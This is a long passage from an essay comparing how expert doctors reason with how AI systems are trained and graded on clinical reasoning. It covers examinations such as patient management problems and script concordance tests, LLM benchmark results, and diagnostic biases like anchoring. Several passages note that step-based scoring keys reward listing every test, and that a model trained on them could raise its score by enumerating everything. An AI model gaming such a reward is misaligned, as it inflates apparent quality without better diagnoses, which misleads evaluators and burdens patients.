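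Experts also seem to compare new patients with particular patients they remember. Norman and the psychologist Lee Brooks studied this with colleagues by controlling which earlier cases people saw. In one experiment, first-year medical students learned rules for diagnosing six skin diseases and practised on 24 slides. Some later slides were ambiguous and resembled a practice slide in ways that were irrelevant under the rules, such as where on the body the rash appeared. Students diagnosed these slides correctly 94% of the time when the similar practice slide showed the same disease, but only 38% of the time when it showed a different one, even though they had the rules in front of them. These were beginners, but Schmidt and Boshuizen say that studies of experts gave similar results.

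### Reasoning forward from the findings

One description of expert reasoning looked like a process that could be taught. Vimla Patel and Guy Groen asked seven cardiologists to explain a case of endocarditis. Those who got the diagnosis right reasoned forward, from the findings to the disease, while the others also reasoned backward, starting with a possible disease and looking for findings to fit it. In Norman's example of forward reasoning, a patient has crushing chest pain that spreads down the left arm, so a heart attack is likely. A doctor reasoning backward wonders whether it could be a heart attack, notes that the pain is crushing, and then considers an infection instead.

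Norman doubts that forward reasoning is what makes experts succeed. The cardiologists explained the case after reading it, and a doctor who already knows the answer can easily give an orderly explanation that leads to it. Forward reasoning may therefore be a result of getting the diagnosis right. He and his colleagues tested this by encouraging students to reason forward or backward when interpreting electrocardiograms, which are recordings of the heart's electrical activity. The students who did best combined the two and began with backward reasoning. This doesn't settle how cardiologists think, but it is a good reason not to train people or AI systems to reason forward just because successful experts appear to.

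### What a doctor can report

Over the same period, psychologists were debating whether people can report their own thinking at all. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that people often can't see what caused their judgements and instead offer a reason that sounds plausible. In one of their studies, shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings, which were identical. They preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one. None mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied it when the researchers suggested it.

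K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon answered in 1980 that the accuracy of people's reports about their own thinking depends on what researchers ask and when. People can say what is passing through their minds as they work on a problem, and doing so needn't change how they solve it. Their reports are less reliable when they answer later, or when someone asks them to explain why they did something. On this view, Nisbett and Wilson had asked shoppers about an influence the shoppers had never noticed. But Ericsson and Simon accepted that when people recognise something immediately, only the result comes to mind, so they have no intermediate steps to report.

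The two views disagree less about diagnosis than the dispute suggests. A doctor can reliably report wondering about a clot and which question they asked to test the idea. On either view, they may be unable to say why a clot came to mind. The early studies found that experts differ from students mainly in which hypotheses come to mind, so a complete transcript of a doctor's conscious reasoning can still omit what makes the doctor an expert.

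In an experiment with electrocardiograms, trainee doctors studied examples that included a heart attack. Half were told that the heart attack patient was a 55-year-old banker, and the other half that the patient was an 80-year-old woman. Later, they all saw an ambiguous recording from a 55-year-old banker with a different heart problem. Norman reports that accuracy was 23% when the new patient misleadingly resembled an earlier one and 46% otherwise. He concludes that the trainees were unaware of the comparison, since nobody would knowingly diagnose a heart attack because the patient worked in a bank. The researchers discovered the comparison's influence by changing the patient's description, and experimenters now use much the same method to test whether a language model's stated reasoning is faithful to how it reached its answer.

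The doctors' reports also had more ordinary weaknesses. By Ericsson and Simon's standard, McMaster's video reviews were poorer evidence than live thinking aloud, because participants already knew how the consultation had gone. The concern with the Michigan State reports was that talking might change the thinking. Sprafka (1973), in *The Effect of Hypothesis Generation and Verbalization*, had 30 medical students solve three simulated cases, some of them aloud and some silently. Talking made little difference overall, though it led to more hypotheses on one case. This is fairly reassuring, but 30 students are too few to rule out a modest effect, and the experiment wasn't designed to show whether the spoken reports were complete.

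### What is left to imitate

Patients' notes contain even less of a doctor's reasoning than these transcripts do. Yi, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Reasoning in the Age of AI*, surveyed 39 physicians and interviewed four. On a five-point scale, the physicians averaged 3.21 for how much of their reasoning they consciously put into words and write down, and 3.54 for how much they rely on intuition and struggle to explain themselves. They said that notes tend to record conclusions and leave out uncertainty and alternative diagnoses. A senior lung specialist described becoming concerned by small changes in patients' appearance or breathing before being able to say why. Yi and colleagues warn that a system trained on notes may learn what doctors document and miss the reasoning behind it.

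The warning is plausible, but the survey can't show how much is missing. A score of 3.21 isn't a share of a doctor's reasoning, and doctors can't estimate how much of their thinking they are unaware of. Yi and colleagues acknowledge that physicians may rationalise when they describe past cases. But the same physicians rated explicit reasoning (3.95) higher than intuition (3.62), so they at least believe they could state much of their reasoning.

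Attempts to teach students the visible parts of expert reasoning have had disappointing results. Experts tend to restate symptoms in abstract, paired terms, such as acute or chronic, and large joint or small joint. Doctors who use these terms more often tend to diagnose better. Norman describes an experiment that trained students to use them. The students did so much more often, which raised their process fidelity in this report's terms, but their diagnoses were no more accurate.

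McMaster tried something similar with a whole curriculum. According to *Problem solving skills versus knowledge acquisition* (Servant-Miklos, 2018), Barrows believed that medical schools could teach clinical reasoning as a general skill, and from 1977 McMaster moved towards a curriculum built around solving patients' problems. It abandoned this approach in 1993 because many students were failing the national medical examination. The curriculum changed many things at once, and the examination may have rewarded factual knowledge more than medical practice does. Still, the episode suggests that students needed medical knowledge as well as a method of reasoning.

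Despite these failures, AI systems might still gain something from imitating experts' steps. The students in the early studies already formed and tested hypotheses when they entered medical school, so lessons in the method had little to add. A language model might not do this without training, and imitation could then teach it to, though that wouldn't make it an expert. Norman recommends that students practise on many varied cases and get feedback on each, which is closer to training on results than to copying an expert's reasoning.

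### Steps on hard cases

The best argument for imitating experts' steps is that experts use explicit steps on hard cases, which is also where doctors most need help. Elstein and Schwarz (2002), in *Clinical problem solving and diagnostic decision making*, conclude that experienced doctors probably test hypotheses only on difficult cases and otherwise recognise the disease or retrieve the answer from memory. The kidney specialists were working through causes explicitly when they outperformed novices. A record of their reasoning would probably contain much of what produced the diagnosis, whereas a record of a routine case might contain little more than the name of the disease. A developer could reasonably train on experts' steps for hard cases and on their results for the rest.

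It is difficult to tell which cases are hard. Elstein and Schwarz point out that this depends on the doctor's knowledge and experience. A case that is routine for a cardiologist could be hard for a language model, and the cardiologist would then leave few steps for the model to copy. Norman notes that nobody knows how experts realise that a case doesn't fit the usual pattern. The breathless woman had swollen ankles and known heart failure, so her case looked easy, and her doctor may have seen no reason to slow down. Fast judgments like this are often right, but they have well-known biases.

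A language model could avoid part of this problem by reasoning at length about every case, which would take it far less time than it would take a doctor. But it would still have to think of the right disease. On one of Sprafka's cases, the students who scored poorly had either never thought of the correct diagnosis or had thought of it and dropped it. Writing out the steps might stop a model from dismissing a clot too early, but it won't help the model test for a clot it never considered.

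## Examinations that grade the steps of reasoning

Medical schools have tried something like process supervision on people. From the 1960s, examiners used patient management problems, which simulated a consultation on paper and later on a computer. The candidate read a patient's complaint and chose what to ask, what to examine and which tests to order, seeing the result of each choice. A panel of experts had assigned points to every choice, and these determined the candidate's score. Examiners hoped to measure how a doctor works through a case, not just whether the final answer is right.

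The table shows an invented scoring key for the breathless woman, with the choices of a thorough student and an efficient expert.

| Choice | Points available | Student | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask when the breathlessness started | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ask about recent surgery or time in bed | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Ask about chest pain | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ask about fever, cough, smoking, medicines and family history | 5 | 5 | 0 |
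| Measure pulse and oxygen level | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Listen to the lungs | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Examine the abdomen | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Order a chest X-ray | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Order blood tests and an electrocardiogram | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Order a CT scan to look for a clot | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| **Total** | **20** | **16** | **12** |

The student scores 80% and the expert 60%, even though the student never orders the scan and so never finds the clot. The panel could make the scan worth more, but it would have to raise the value from 4 points to more than 8 for the expert to come out ahead. It could also deduct points for wasted effort, but none of the student's questions is unreasonable for a breathless patient. An AI system trained on this key would have the same incentive, because its reward would be the sum of its step scores, which it could raise by asking about everything.

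Experts on real panels had trouble agreeing on a key because they differed considerably over how many points a choice deserved and over the best route through the case. This makes sense if doctors build their illness scripts from the particular patients they have seen. It also makes it harder to train a system on expert steps as if there were one correct sequence. Two good cardiologists may reach the same diagnosis by different routes, and one would lose points under a key based on the other's route.

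Candidates' scores on one case also barely predicted their scores on another. The correlations were only about 0.1 to 0.2, another instance of content specificity. By the standard formula for combining test items, an examination would need 16 to 36 cases before real differences between candidates accounted for 80% of the variation in scores. At half an hour per case, testing would take 8 to 18 hours.

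The most damaging result was that practising doctors generally scored lower than final-year students and doctors in their first two years after graduation. Experienced doctors usually need less information to reach a diagnosis, so a marking key that gives marks for gathering information penalises them for their expertise.

*OSCE checklists do not capture increasing levels of expertise* (Hodges et al., 1999) found a similar problem in clinical skills examinations, where candidates interview standardised patients. Fourteen students, 14 family medicine residents (doctors in specialist training) and 14 experienced family physicians each conducted two 15-minute interviews. An examiner filled in a checklist and rated each interview as a whole. The experienced physicians did significantly worse than both other groups on the checklist and significantly better on the overall rating, yet the accuracy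 of the three groups' diagnoses didn't differ significantly. Two interviews per candidate are too few to rule out a modest difference in accuracy, but neither the checklist nor the overall rating clearly identified the better diagnosticians.

### Grading only the decisive choices

In the late 1980s and early 1990s, examiners responded with key-feature questions, which grade only the few decisions that matter most in a case. For the breathless woman, a candidate might read a short description, name up to three likely diagnoses and choose the next test. Candidates would earn credit for including a clot and for ordering the scan. The expert would get full marks, while the student would get none if their list left out a clot.

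This removed much of the difficulty, because experts can agree that a scan was essential even if they would have asked different questions beforehand. Short cases also let an examiner test many problems in an hour, so a candidate's score depends less on which cases happen to come up.

However, key-feature questions reveal little about why a candidate made a decision. Someone who orders a CT scan for every breathless patient would pass this one, and only a second case, in which a scan was unnecessary, would expose the habit. A developer could copy the approach by rewarding a system for a few decisive steps without constraining the rest of its reasoning. But someone has to identify the decisive steps, which is much easier once the outcome is known, as when the scan has shown the clot. Key-feature grading is therefore somewhere between process and outcome supervision.

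### Scoring agreement with a panel

The script concordance test examines reasoning one inference at a time. Each question presents a short case, a diagnosis or plan under consideration, and a new finding. The candidate judges how the finding changes the likelihood of the diagnosis or the value of the plan, typically on a scale from −2 to +2. The score reflects how well these judgements match those of a panel of experts (Fournier, Demeester and Charlin, 2008, *Script Concordance Tests*).

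Suppose a doctor suspects that the breathless woman has a clot, then learns that her D-dimer is high. Six of ten experts choose +1, three choose +2 and one chooses 0. Under the usual scoring method, the most popular answer earns a full point and the others earn credit in proportion to their popularity, so +2 earns half a point and 0 earns a sixth.

This method allows for disagreement between good doctors, but it rewards agreement with the panel whether or not the panel is right. Heart failure also raises D-dimer, so a high result might be almost useless for diagnosing a clot in patients like her. If a new study showed this, a candidate who had read it and answered 0 would score lower than candidates who hadn't. The method can also give credit for both −1 and +1 on the same question, although a finding can't make a clot both more and less likely in the same patient.

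Lineberry, Kreiter and Bordage (2013), in *Threats to validity in the use and interpretation of script concordance test scores*, identified a more practical flaw, which is that extreme answers tend to earn less credit than answers near the middle of the scale. They reanalysed an earlier test and found that someone who answered 0, the midpoint, to every question would have outscored most of the people who took it.

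That flaw complicates the largest study to give the test to language models, which McCoy and colleagues published in *NEJM AI* in 2025. They assembled 750 questions from ten collections covering several countries and specialties, and compared ten models with 1,070 medical students, 193 residents and 300 attending physicians, who have completed their specialist training. According to PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?*, OpenAI's o3 scored highest, at 67.8%, followed by GPT-4o at 63.9%. Three other models, o1-preview, DeepSeek R1 and a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored between 52% and 58%. The models equalled or beat students on several of the tests but didn't reach the level of senior residents or attending physicians.

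The models revised their judgements too readily. They chose −2 and +2 more often than they should have, and Pittman's *Teaching AI to Think Like a Clinician* quotes the study as saying they "underused the 0 response". This could be a serious fault in a hospital, where many findings have no bearing on the diagnosis. But because of how the test treats extreme answers, a model could also lose points just for choosing them more often than the panel did. The published scores don't separate bad judgement from this difference in style.

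An earlier version of the study, *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, called it surprising that o1-preview, which reasons at length before answering, scored below GPT-4o, which doesn't. Jiang and colleagues suggest that training in step-by-step reasoning may encourage models to commit prematurely. It might, but o3 also reasons at length, and it had the highest score of all. The models differ in too many other ways for this comparison to settle the question.

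A better answer key would be based on patient data. To find out how much a high D-dimer should raise suspicion of a clot, researchers can count how many patients with that result turn out to have one. That count doesn't depend on what a panel believes, although it is harder to obtain for the ambiguous situations that the script concordance test was designed for.

### A reasoning model against physicians

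*Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) used a key of this kind in one of six experiments that compared OpenAI's o1 models with physicians. In five primary-care cases, o1-preview estimated the probability of a disease before and after a test. An expert panel had derived the reference values from published research. Estimates from the 553 clinicians who had answered the same questions varied much more than the model's. In one case, of suspected heart disease, the model was also far more accurate than the clinicians after the test result was known.

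Most of the other experiments graded written answers. One used R-IDEA, a ten-point scale for clinical notes that covers the patient summary, differential diagnosis, explanation of the reasoning and discussion of alternatives. The table gives the main comparisons.

| Cases | What earned credit | Model | Physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 teaching cases, at four stages | Written reasoning (share with a perfect R-IDEA score) | 78 of 80 | 28 of 80 (attending physicians); 16 of 72 (residents) |
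| 5 management cases | Items on a list compiled by experts (median score) | 89% | 34% |
| 6 diagnostic cases | Diagnoses, evidence for and against, next steps (median score) | 97% | 74% |
| 76 emergency patients, on arrival | The right or a very close diagnosis among five | 67.1% | 55.3% and 50.0% |
| The same patients, on admission to a ward | The right or a very close diagnosis among five | 81.6% | 78.9% and 69.7% |

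The 89% to 34% result attracted the most attention, but it may partly reflect the old fault of patient management problems. allenlimd examined the scoring key in *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, a critique that also appeared as a letter on *Science*'s website. One question, on unexplained weight loss, offered 19 points across 22 items and deducted nothing for unnecessary tests. A CT scan of the abdomen earned one point, as did asking whether the patient could afford food. A model that lists everything will do well on such a question, as thorough students did on patient management problems.

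Another of the experiments, in which physicians graded the model's plans for further tests, gives an even plainer example. For a patient who turned out to have Crohn's disease, a bowel disorder, o1-preview proposed more than 30 tests, including a bone marrow biopsy. A real patient would have had to undergo those tests, and someone would have had to pay for them. The graders still rated the plan "helpful", one step below full marks.

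Long lists can't be the whole explanation, though. GPT-4 can also write at length, yet it scored only 42% on the management cases. o1-preview was better in some other way, even if longer lists account for some of the improvement. The physicians' scores also came from an earlier study with different graders, and those physicians had less reason than an examination candidate to write down every sensible test. And because performance varies so much between cases, another five cases could have produced a very different gap.

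The emergency experiment is the most convincing of the six. The model and two attending physicians listed possible diagnoses from the same records, and the graders could rarely tell whose list they were marking. The graders compared each list with a final diagnosis, which they had established from the patient's whole record, including follow-up visits, according to the preprint *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024). That diagnosis is close to a verified outcome, but the experiment measured only results, since nobody graded the reasoning behind the lists. The model did better than both physicians when patients arrived, by 12 and 17 percentage points, but by the time patients were admitted, its lead over the stronger physician was less than 3 points.

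### What a written case leaves out

Written cases may favor language models because a doctor has already done part of the work. Someone noticed the woman's swollen ankles, chose to record them, and left out many other observations. *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?* (Narang, 2026) quotes Adam Rodman, a senior author of the *Science* study, as saying that the models are "really good at integrating information that a physician curates" but not at the rest of the diagnostic process, such as hearing hesitation in a patient's voice.

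Using real emergency records partly answers this objection, because nobody had tidied them for teaching. The model's lead over the physicians was largest when patients arrived, which was when the notes contained the least. But the physicians, like the model, saw only text, so they missed whatever they would have learned from meeting the patient. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Gustavo Carneiro of the University of Surrey points out that the task was to offer a second opinion, not to make decisions in real time or manage the patient.

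The records also contained other people's opinions. According to the preprint, the text on arrival included a nurse's presumptive diagnosis, and the text on admission included the treating doctors' assessment and plan. The later scores therefore show how well the model and the physicians judged cases that colleagues had already worked up. If those colleagues had written "worsening heart failure" in the breathless woman's notes, a good second opinion would have had to differ from theirs. An average over 76 patients doesn't show how often the model rejected a colleague's mistaken diagnosis.

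### New rubrics for written reasoning

Researchers are now designing rubrics for language models, and some of these address the faults of the older examinations. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) sets out seven areas, each scored from 1 to 5. The rubric gives credit for any clinically valid route, which would help where experts disagree. It marks down repetition and irrelevant steps, and it flags dangerous errors separately so that good marks elsewhere can't hide them. These features are sensible, but nobody has yet tested whether two doctors using the rubric would give the same scores.

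Treating dangerous errors separately looks especially worthwhile. In their earlier review, Jiang and colleagues describe a study by Ismail and colleagues that graded models on five deliberately difficult cases using 184 criteria, weighted by importance. The models met 80% to 90% of the simple, low-stakes criteria but only 32% to 42% of those essential to safety. With equal weights, the many easy items would have made the models look much safer than they were. Examiners adopted key-feature questions for the same reason. However, five difficult cases don't show how often models miss steps essential to safety in ordinary practice.

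Agha and colleagues plan a fuller test of REACT-AI, the 13-part instrument they have proposed. They will run six models with and without extended reasoning, three times each, on five invented urgent-care cases. Human raters will score the resulting 180 answers, along with answers from medical students and a panel of experts. AI judges will score the same answers, but no model will score answers from its own model family, because models tend to give those higher scores. If the AI scores agree closely enough with the human scores, the AI judges will then score 3,600 answers to another 100 cases.

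The criteria for "closely enough" include a weighted kappa of at least 0.60, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Seven clinician-educators reached 0.56 with the instrument's predecessor, so the threshold for the AI judges is slightly higher than the agreement people have reached with a similar tool.

Agha and colleagues expect the experts to outscore every other group by about 2 to 3 points on a scale from 4 to 12. On patient management problems, students outscored experts. The protocol measures the gap but doesn't require one before the instrument is used, which seems too lenient. If students outscored the experts again, a high score for a language model would be hard to interpret. Results are due in winter 2027.

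### Good scores and right diagnoses

An instrument can be reliable and fair to experts and still fail to identify the systems that get diagnoses right. In a 2024 study in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, Cabral and colleagues used R-IDEA to compare GPT-4 with 21 attending physicians and 18 residents. HealthDay (2024) reports median scores of 10 for GPT-4, 9 for the attending physicians and 8 for the residents. But GPT-4's diagnoses were only about as accurate as the physicians', according to MDedge, and Mitchell (2024) reports in a hospital news article, *Chatbot Outperformed Physicians in Clinical Reasoning in Head-To-Head Study*, that GPT-4 was "just plain wrong" significantly more often.

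R-IDEA measures how well someone has written up their reasoning, so a note can score well with a clear summary, a full differential diagnosis and a well-argued conclusion that is mistaken. Language models are very good at producing the expected parts of a document, while doctors write notes in a hurry for colleagues who can fill in the gaps.

Brodeur and colleagues found a similar mismatch with a stronger model. On the teaching cases where o1-preview earned nearly perfect R-IDEA scores, its first list included a median of 92% of the diagnoses a doctor must not miss, which was not significantly higher than the figure for attending physicians or residents. This comparison used only 18 cases, so it could have missed a real advantage, but any advantage was evidently much smaller than the one in written reasoning.

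The scoring key for the six diagnostic cases gave at most 2 points for the final diagnosis and up to 6 for suggesting what to do next, according to Brodeur and colleagues. A candidate could therefore choose the wrong disease and still get a high mark for reasoning. That may be fair to a student who reasoned well from misleading evidence, but it makes the total a poor guide to accuracy.

Models can also do badly on the steps and well on the result. Rao and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models on 29 standard cases, giving them the information in stages. As reported in TechTarget's *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning, study finds*, the models named the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time when they had all the information, but failed to give an appropriate differential more than 80% of the time. Jiang and colleagues consider this the clearest argument for grading the steps. The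 argument is good if the models will be used early in a consultation, when a doctor has to decide which tests to order. The result is weaker evidence that poor steps lead to wrong answers, because these models usually got the answer right once the tests were done.

None of these studies tested whether individual responses with better-graded reasoning more often reached a verified diagnosis. The closest evidence is still the finding by Neufeld and colleagues that medical students' results were related to the content of their hypotheses. If a step score predicts accuracy mainly because it gives credit for thinking of the right disease, whoever writes the scoring key has to know what the right disease was.

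## Where expert shortcuts work and where they fail

The breathless woman's doctor recognised heart failure quickly and looked no further. Dual-process theory, which medical researchers borrowed from psychology, calls this fast thinking, or System 1, which recognises patterns with little effort and mostly outside awareness. Slow thinking, or System 2, applies rules and works through the evidence deliberately. Schmidt and Mamede say that in diagnosis, fast thinking produces the hypotheses and slow thinking checks them. In *Dual process models of clinical reasoning*, Norman, Pelaccia and colleagues add that fast thinking draws largely on experience with patients, and slow thinking on formal knowledge.

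Fast thinking works well most of the time. Gruppen and colleagues found in 1988 that primary care doctors had the right diagnosis in 78% of cases after hearing only the patient's main complaint. Pelaccia and colleagues reported in 2014 that emergency physicians formed a quarter of their hypotheses before meeting the patient. Those early ideas must come from what other people have said or written, so a misleading note can do harm before the consultation starts.

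### Availability, anchoring and premature closure

Researchers have named dozens of biases that could lead a doctor to the wrong diagnosis, and three fit the breathless woman's case especially well. Availability bias means judging a disease likely because it comes to mind easily. Her doctor might have treated several patients with heart failure that week. Anchoring means fixing on an early piece of information and failing to adjust when more arrives, as her doctor might have done after reading "heart failure" in a nurse's note. Premature closure means no longer considering reasonable alternatives after reaching a diagnosis, as her doctor did with heart failure.

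These biases can spread from one doctor to the next. *An elderly woman with 'heart failure'* (Mull, Reilly and Myers, 2015) describes a breathless woman whom an emergency doctor handed over to the night team as a heart failure patient. The night team's problem list included no other diagnosis. Two junior doctors later suspected a lung disease, but their senior dismissed the idea and they didn't raise it again. On the fourth day the team learned that she had been taking a drug that suppresses the immune system, and a heart scan came back normal. She had tuberculosis, and she died of it. By then several doctors had recorded or repeated the heart failure diagnosis, and a system trained on her notes would treat that repetition as agreement.

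### Evidence that shortcuts cause errors

*Diagnostic Error in Internal Medicine* (Graber, Franklin and Gordon, 2005) reviewed 100 diagnostic errors found through autopsies, quality checks and voluntary reports. Ninety of the errors involved injury, including 33 deaths. Seven were nobody's fault. In the other 93, the reviewers counted 548 contributing factors, or almost six per case. System problems such as poor communication contributed to 65% of the errors, and problems with doctors' thinking to 74%. Premature closure, or settling on a diagnosis too early, was the most common single cause, while faulty or inadequate knowledge was uncommon.

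This method is flawed because the reviewers knew each diagnosis was wrong. A doctor who settles on heart failure when the patient has a clot has, almost by definition, stopped looking too soon. Doctors also stop early in cases they get right, but the review included none of those for comparison.

In 2016, Zwaan and colleagues asked experts on diagnostic error to look for biases in written accounts of cases where two diagnoses were equally probable. The experts' agreement about which biases were present was close to zero. Hindsight also affected their judgments, since they found twice as many biases when the doctor's choice turned out to be wrong, although the reasoning was the same.

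Researchers can avoid the problem of hindsight by planting the misleading information themselves. In *Effect of availability bias and reflective reasoning on diagnostic accuracy* (2010), Mamede, van Gog and colleagues had 36 residents in Rotterdam evaluate the diagnoses of six cases. The residents then gave quick diagnoses for eight new cases, four of which resembled earlier ones but had different causes. Second-year residents averaged 1.55 out of 4 on the look-alikes and 2.19 on the rest, and they gave the earlier disease twice as often when they had recently seen it. But first-year residents did better on the look-alikes, 2.03 against 1.42, and there was no overall effect when both groups were combined.

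This evidence is shaky because each year had only 18 residents and the two years gave opposite results. Staal, Alsma and colleagues used the same method on 117 residents and did not produce the bias (*The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy*, 2021). But Schmidt, Mamede and colleagues found that residents who had read a Wikipedia entry about a disease six hours earlier scored 0.56 out of 1 on cases resembling it, compared with 0.70 on cases resembling a disease they hadn't read about (*Exposure to Media Information About a Disease Can Cause Doctors to Misdiagnose*). Recent exposure to a disease probably misleads doctors sometimes, but researchers can't reliably reproduce the effect.

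A misleading detail in the case itself seems to have a stronger effect. In *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students*, Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) gave 58 medical students 12 cases, some with a conspicuous detail planted to mislead them. For instance, one patient with cirrhosis of the liver had been treated for prostate cancer years before. Average accuracy was 0.27 out of 1 without such a detail, 0.17 when it came at the end and 0.11 when it came at the beginning. Students also spent about 11% less time per word when the detail came first, which is consistent with premature closure. However, the researchers told students to hurry and said that first impressions are often correct, so the effect may be smaller in ordinary practice.

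The best evidence from real patients comes from cases almost exactly like the breathless woman's. *Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making* (Ly, Shekelle and Song, 2023) covers 108,019 visits to US veterans' emergency departments by people with known heart failure who were short of breath. A triage nurse recorded the reason for each visit before a doctor saw the patient. The note mentioned heart failure in only 4.1% of visits, though every patient had it. The table gives the results, adjusted for differences between patients and in effect comparing each doctor with himself or herself.

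| | Note mentions heart failure | Note doesn't mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Tested for a lung clot | 8.8% | 13.4% |
| Average time to that test, if done | 90 minutes | 75 minutes |
| Given a blood test for heart failure | 78.0% | 71.1% |
| Clot diagnosed in the emergency department | 0.08% | 0.23% |
| Clot diagnosed within 30 days | 1.2% | 1.1% |

The rates of clots after 30 days were nearly the same whether or not the nurse's note mentioned heart failure, which suggests the nurses weren't picking out patients who were unlikely to have clots. Emergency doctors found about 7% of the eventual clots when the note mentioned heart failure and about 21% when it didn't.

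The records can't prove that the note itself caused the difference, because a patient who tells the nurse "it's my heart failure again" will probably tell the doctor the same thing. The data also left out some signs that doctors use, such as swelling in both legs. Ly and colleagues don't know whether the delays harmed anyone, and they think anchoring accounts for only a small part of delayed clot diagnoses.

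### Bias or missing knowledge

Norman and five colleagues argued in 2017 that the case against shortcuts is much weaker than most writing on diagnostic error suggests. They reasoned that if biases in fast thinking cause most errors, hurrying should make doctors less accurate, and teaching them to spot biases should help. If missing knowledge is the main cause, speed should matter little, and only knowledge of the particular diseases should help.

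Experiments suggest that knowledge of diseases helps diagnosis more than training about biases does. Teaching students or residents to recognise specific biases did not improve diagnosis in any of three experiments. In another experiment, a checklist of 25 possible diseases improved doctors' accuracy, while a checklist of questions about their own thinking, including whether they had considered the flaws of mental shortcuts, had no significant benefit.

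In a more direct test, *‘Immunising’ physicians against availability bias in diagnostic reasoning*, Mamede, de Carvalho-Filho and de Faria randomly assigned 91 residents in Brazil to practise telling apart either diseases that cause chronic diarrhoea or diseases that cause jaundice. The residents later saw a case of one disease, followed by similar-looking cases of others. Those who hadn't practised on that group of diseases were twice as likely to wrongly repeat the first diagnosis. Their bias led to errors because they didn't know which findings separated the diseases.

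Bias and lack of knowledge may both contribute to the same diagnostic error. A doctor who anchors on heart failure may also not know that a clot can produce the same symptoms, and a reviewer could attribute the error to either cause. Both sides of the dispute cite the same Dutch study of breathless patients, by Zwaan and colleagues. Norman's group concluded from it that doctors lacked knowledge, while Mull and colleagues emphasise that not giving a probable diagnosis enough consideration contributed to 23% of inaccurate diagnoses.

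*Teaching Critical Thinking* (2019) disputes the claim that missing knowledge is the main problem, and says that doctors need to find out where their reasoning went wrong. It concedes that even the doctor may not be able to see the steps in that reasoning, which makes the advice hard to follow. Norman's group accepts that bias and missing knowledge probably both contribute to errors, and that existing studies can't show how they interact.

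### Does slowing down help?

Telling doctors to slow down has done little to improve their accuracy. In three experiments, participants told to be careful and thorough were only as accurate as those told to go as fast as they could. Staal and colleagues found that residents took an average of 115 seconds on correct diagnoses and 129 seconds on wrong ones. They compared each resident's right answers with the same resident's wrong ones, so better doctors also being faster can't explain the difference.

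Residents are quick on cases they find easy and usually get those right, so the accuracy of their quick answers doesn't show that speed makes anyone accurate. Extreme time pressure reduced accuracy in one experiment with novices, though the constant reminders that they were falling behind may also have made them anxious.

A structured procedure called deliberate reflection has a better record. The doctor lists the findings in the case, marks those that don't fit the working diagnosis, names other diseases that might explain them, and weighs each one. The breathless woman's doctor would notice that her chest X-ray shows less fluid than usual and ask what else could lower her oxygen. In the Rotterdam experiment, reflection raised the second-year residents' scores on the look-alike cases from 1.55 to 2.03, and the first-year residents' from 2.03 to 2.31.

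Those residents were seeing the cases for a second time, which might account for some of the gain. But when Monteiro and colleagues offered residents a second look without a procedure to follow, they changed only 8% of their wrong diagnoses. The procedure itself probably helps, provided the doctor knows enough to use it. In one comparison, reflection helped residents only with complex cases and students only with simple ones. One large experiment with a similar procedure found no benefit, possibly because participants didn't have to look for evidence supporting other diagnoses.

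In all these experiments, doctors were told when to reflect. In an emergency department, they have to recognise for themselves which cases need reflection, and they are poor judges of this. Residents in Staal's experiment were more confident about their correct diagnoses than about their wrong ones, but a resident's average confidence was almost unrelated to their average accuracy.

### Patients whom nobody tested

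Vignettes have known answers, but in practice doctors learn the answer mainly for the patients they choose to test. Sendhil Mullainathan and Ziad Obermeyer addressed this problem in *Diagnosing Physician Error* (2022), a study of how emergency doctors decide whom to test for a heart attack. They trained a machine-learning model to predict which patients' tests would lead to treatment for a blocked artery, using information available at the time of the visit. They compared its predictions with the doctors' decisions.

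Doctors tested many patients whom the model rated as low-risk, and those tests rarely led to treatment, so doctors were testing these patients too much.

Untested patients are harder to assess. A doctor may have had a good reason not to test a patient the model rated as high-risk, based on something missing from the record, such as how the patient looked or described the pain. Mullainathan and Obermeyer therefore checked what happened to these patients after they went home. If the doctors had known something reassuring, the patients should have done well. Instead, many had heart attacks or other serious events, or died, at rates that suggested doctors should have tested them.

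Later events still leave some doubt, since testing can't prevent every heart attack. So Mullainathan and Obermeyer also compared emergency shifts that tested more patients with shifts that tested fewer. Chance largely determines which shift a patient gets, so the two groups of patients should be similar. High-risk patients did better on shifts that tested more, while low-risk patients gained nothing from the extra tests.

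Mullainathan and Obermeyer suggest that doctors deciding whom to test for a heart attack rely on too simple a picture of risk and give too much weight to obvious symptoms such as chest pain. This is a shortcut in the sense of dual-process theory, and it works for the typical patient but fails for people whose heart attacks look like something else. Paying doctors for each test might lead to too many tests, and a shortage of money might lead to too few, but neither easily explains why the same doctors would test low-risk patients and leave high-risk patients untested.

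The study's measure of a useful test depends partly on doctors' decisions, because doctors also choose who gets a stent or a bypass operation. Counting deaths avoids this problem, which is one reason the follow-up of untested patients is so valuable.

### Which errors an imitator inherits

A system trained on many doctors' decisions learns what doctors tend to do with a given kind of patient. Errors that differ from doctor to doctor therefore largely cancel out, but the system still learns the errors that doctors share.

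Suppose the breathless woman's true chance of having a clot is 20%. Doctors who have read the nurse's note estimate 10% on average, but their individual estimates vary, with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points. If their individual errors are independent, the expected squared error of the average of n doctors' estimates is

b² + σ²/n,

where b is the shared bias (10 points) and σ is the spread (8 points). For one doctor this comes to 164, which is a typical error of 12.8 points. For 16 doctors it is 104, or 10.2 points. A million doctors would still be wrong by 10.

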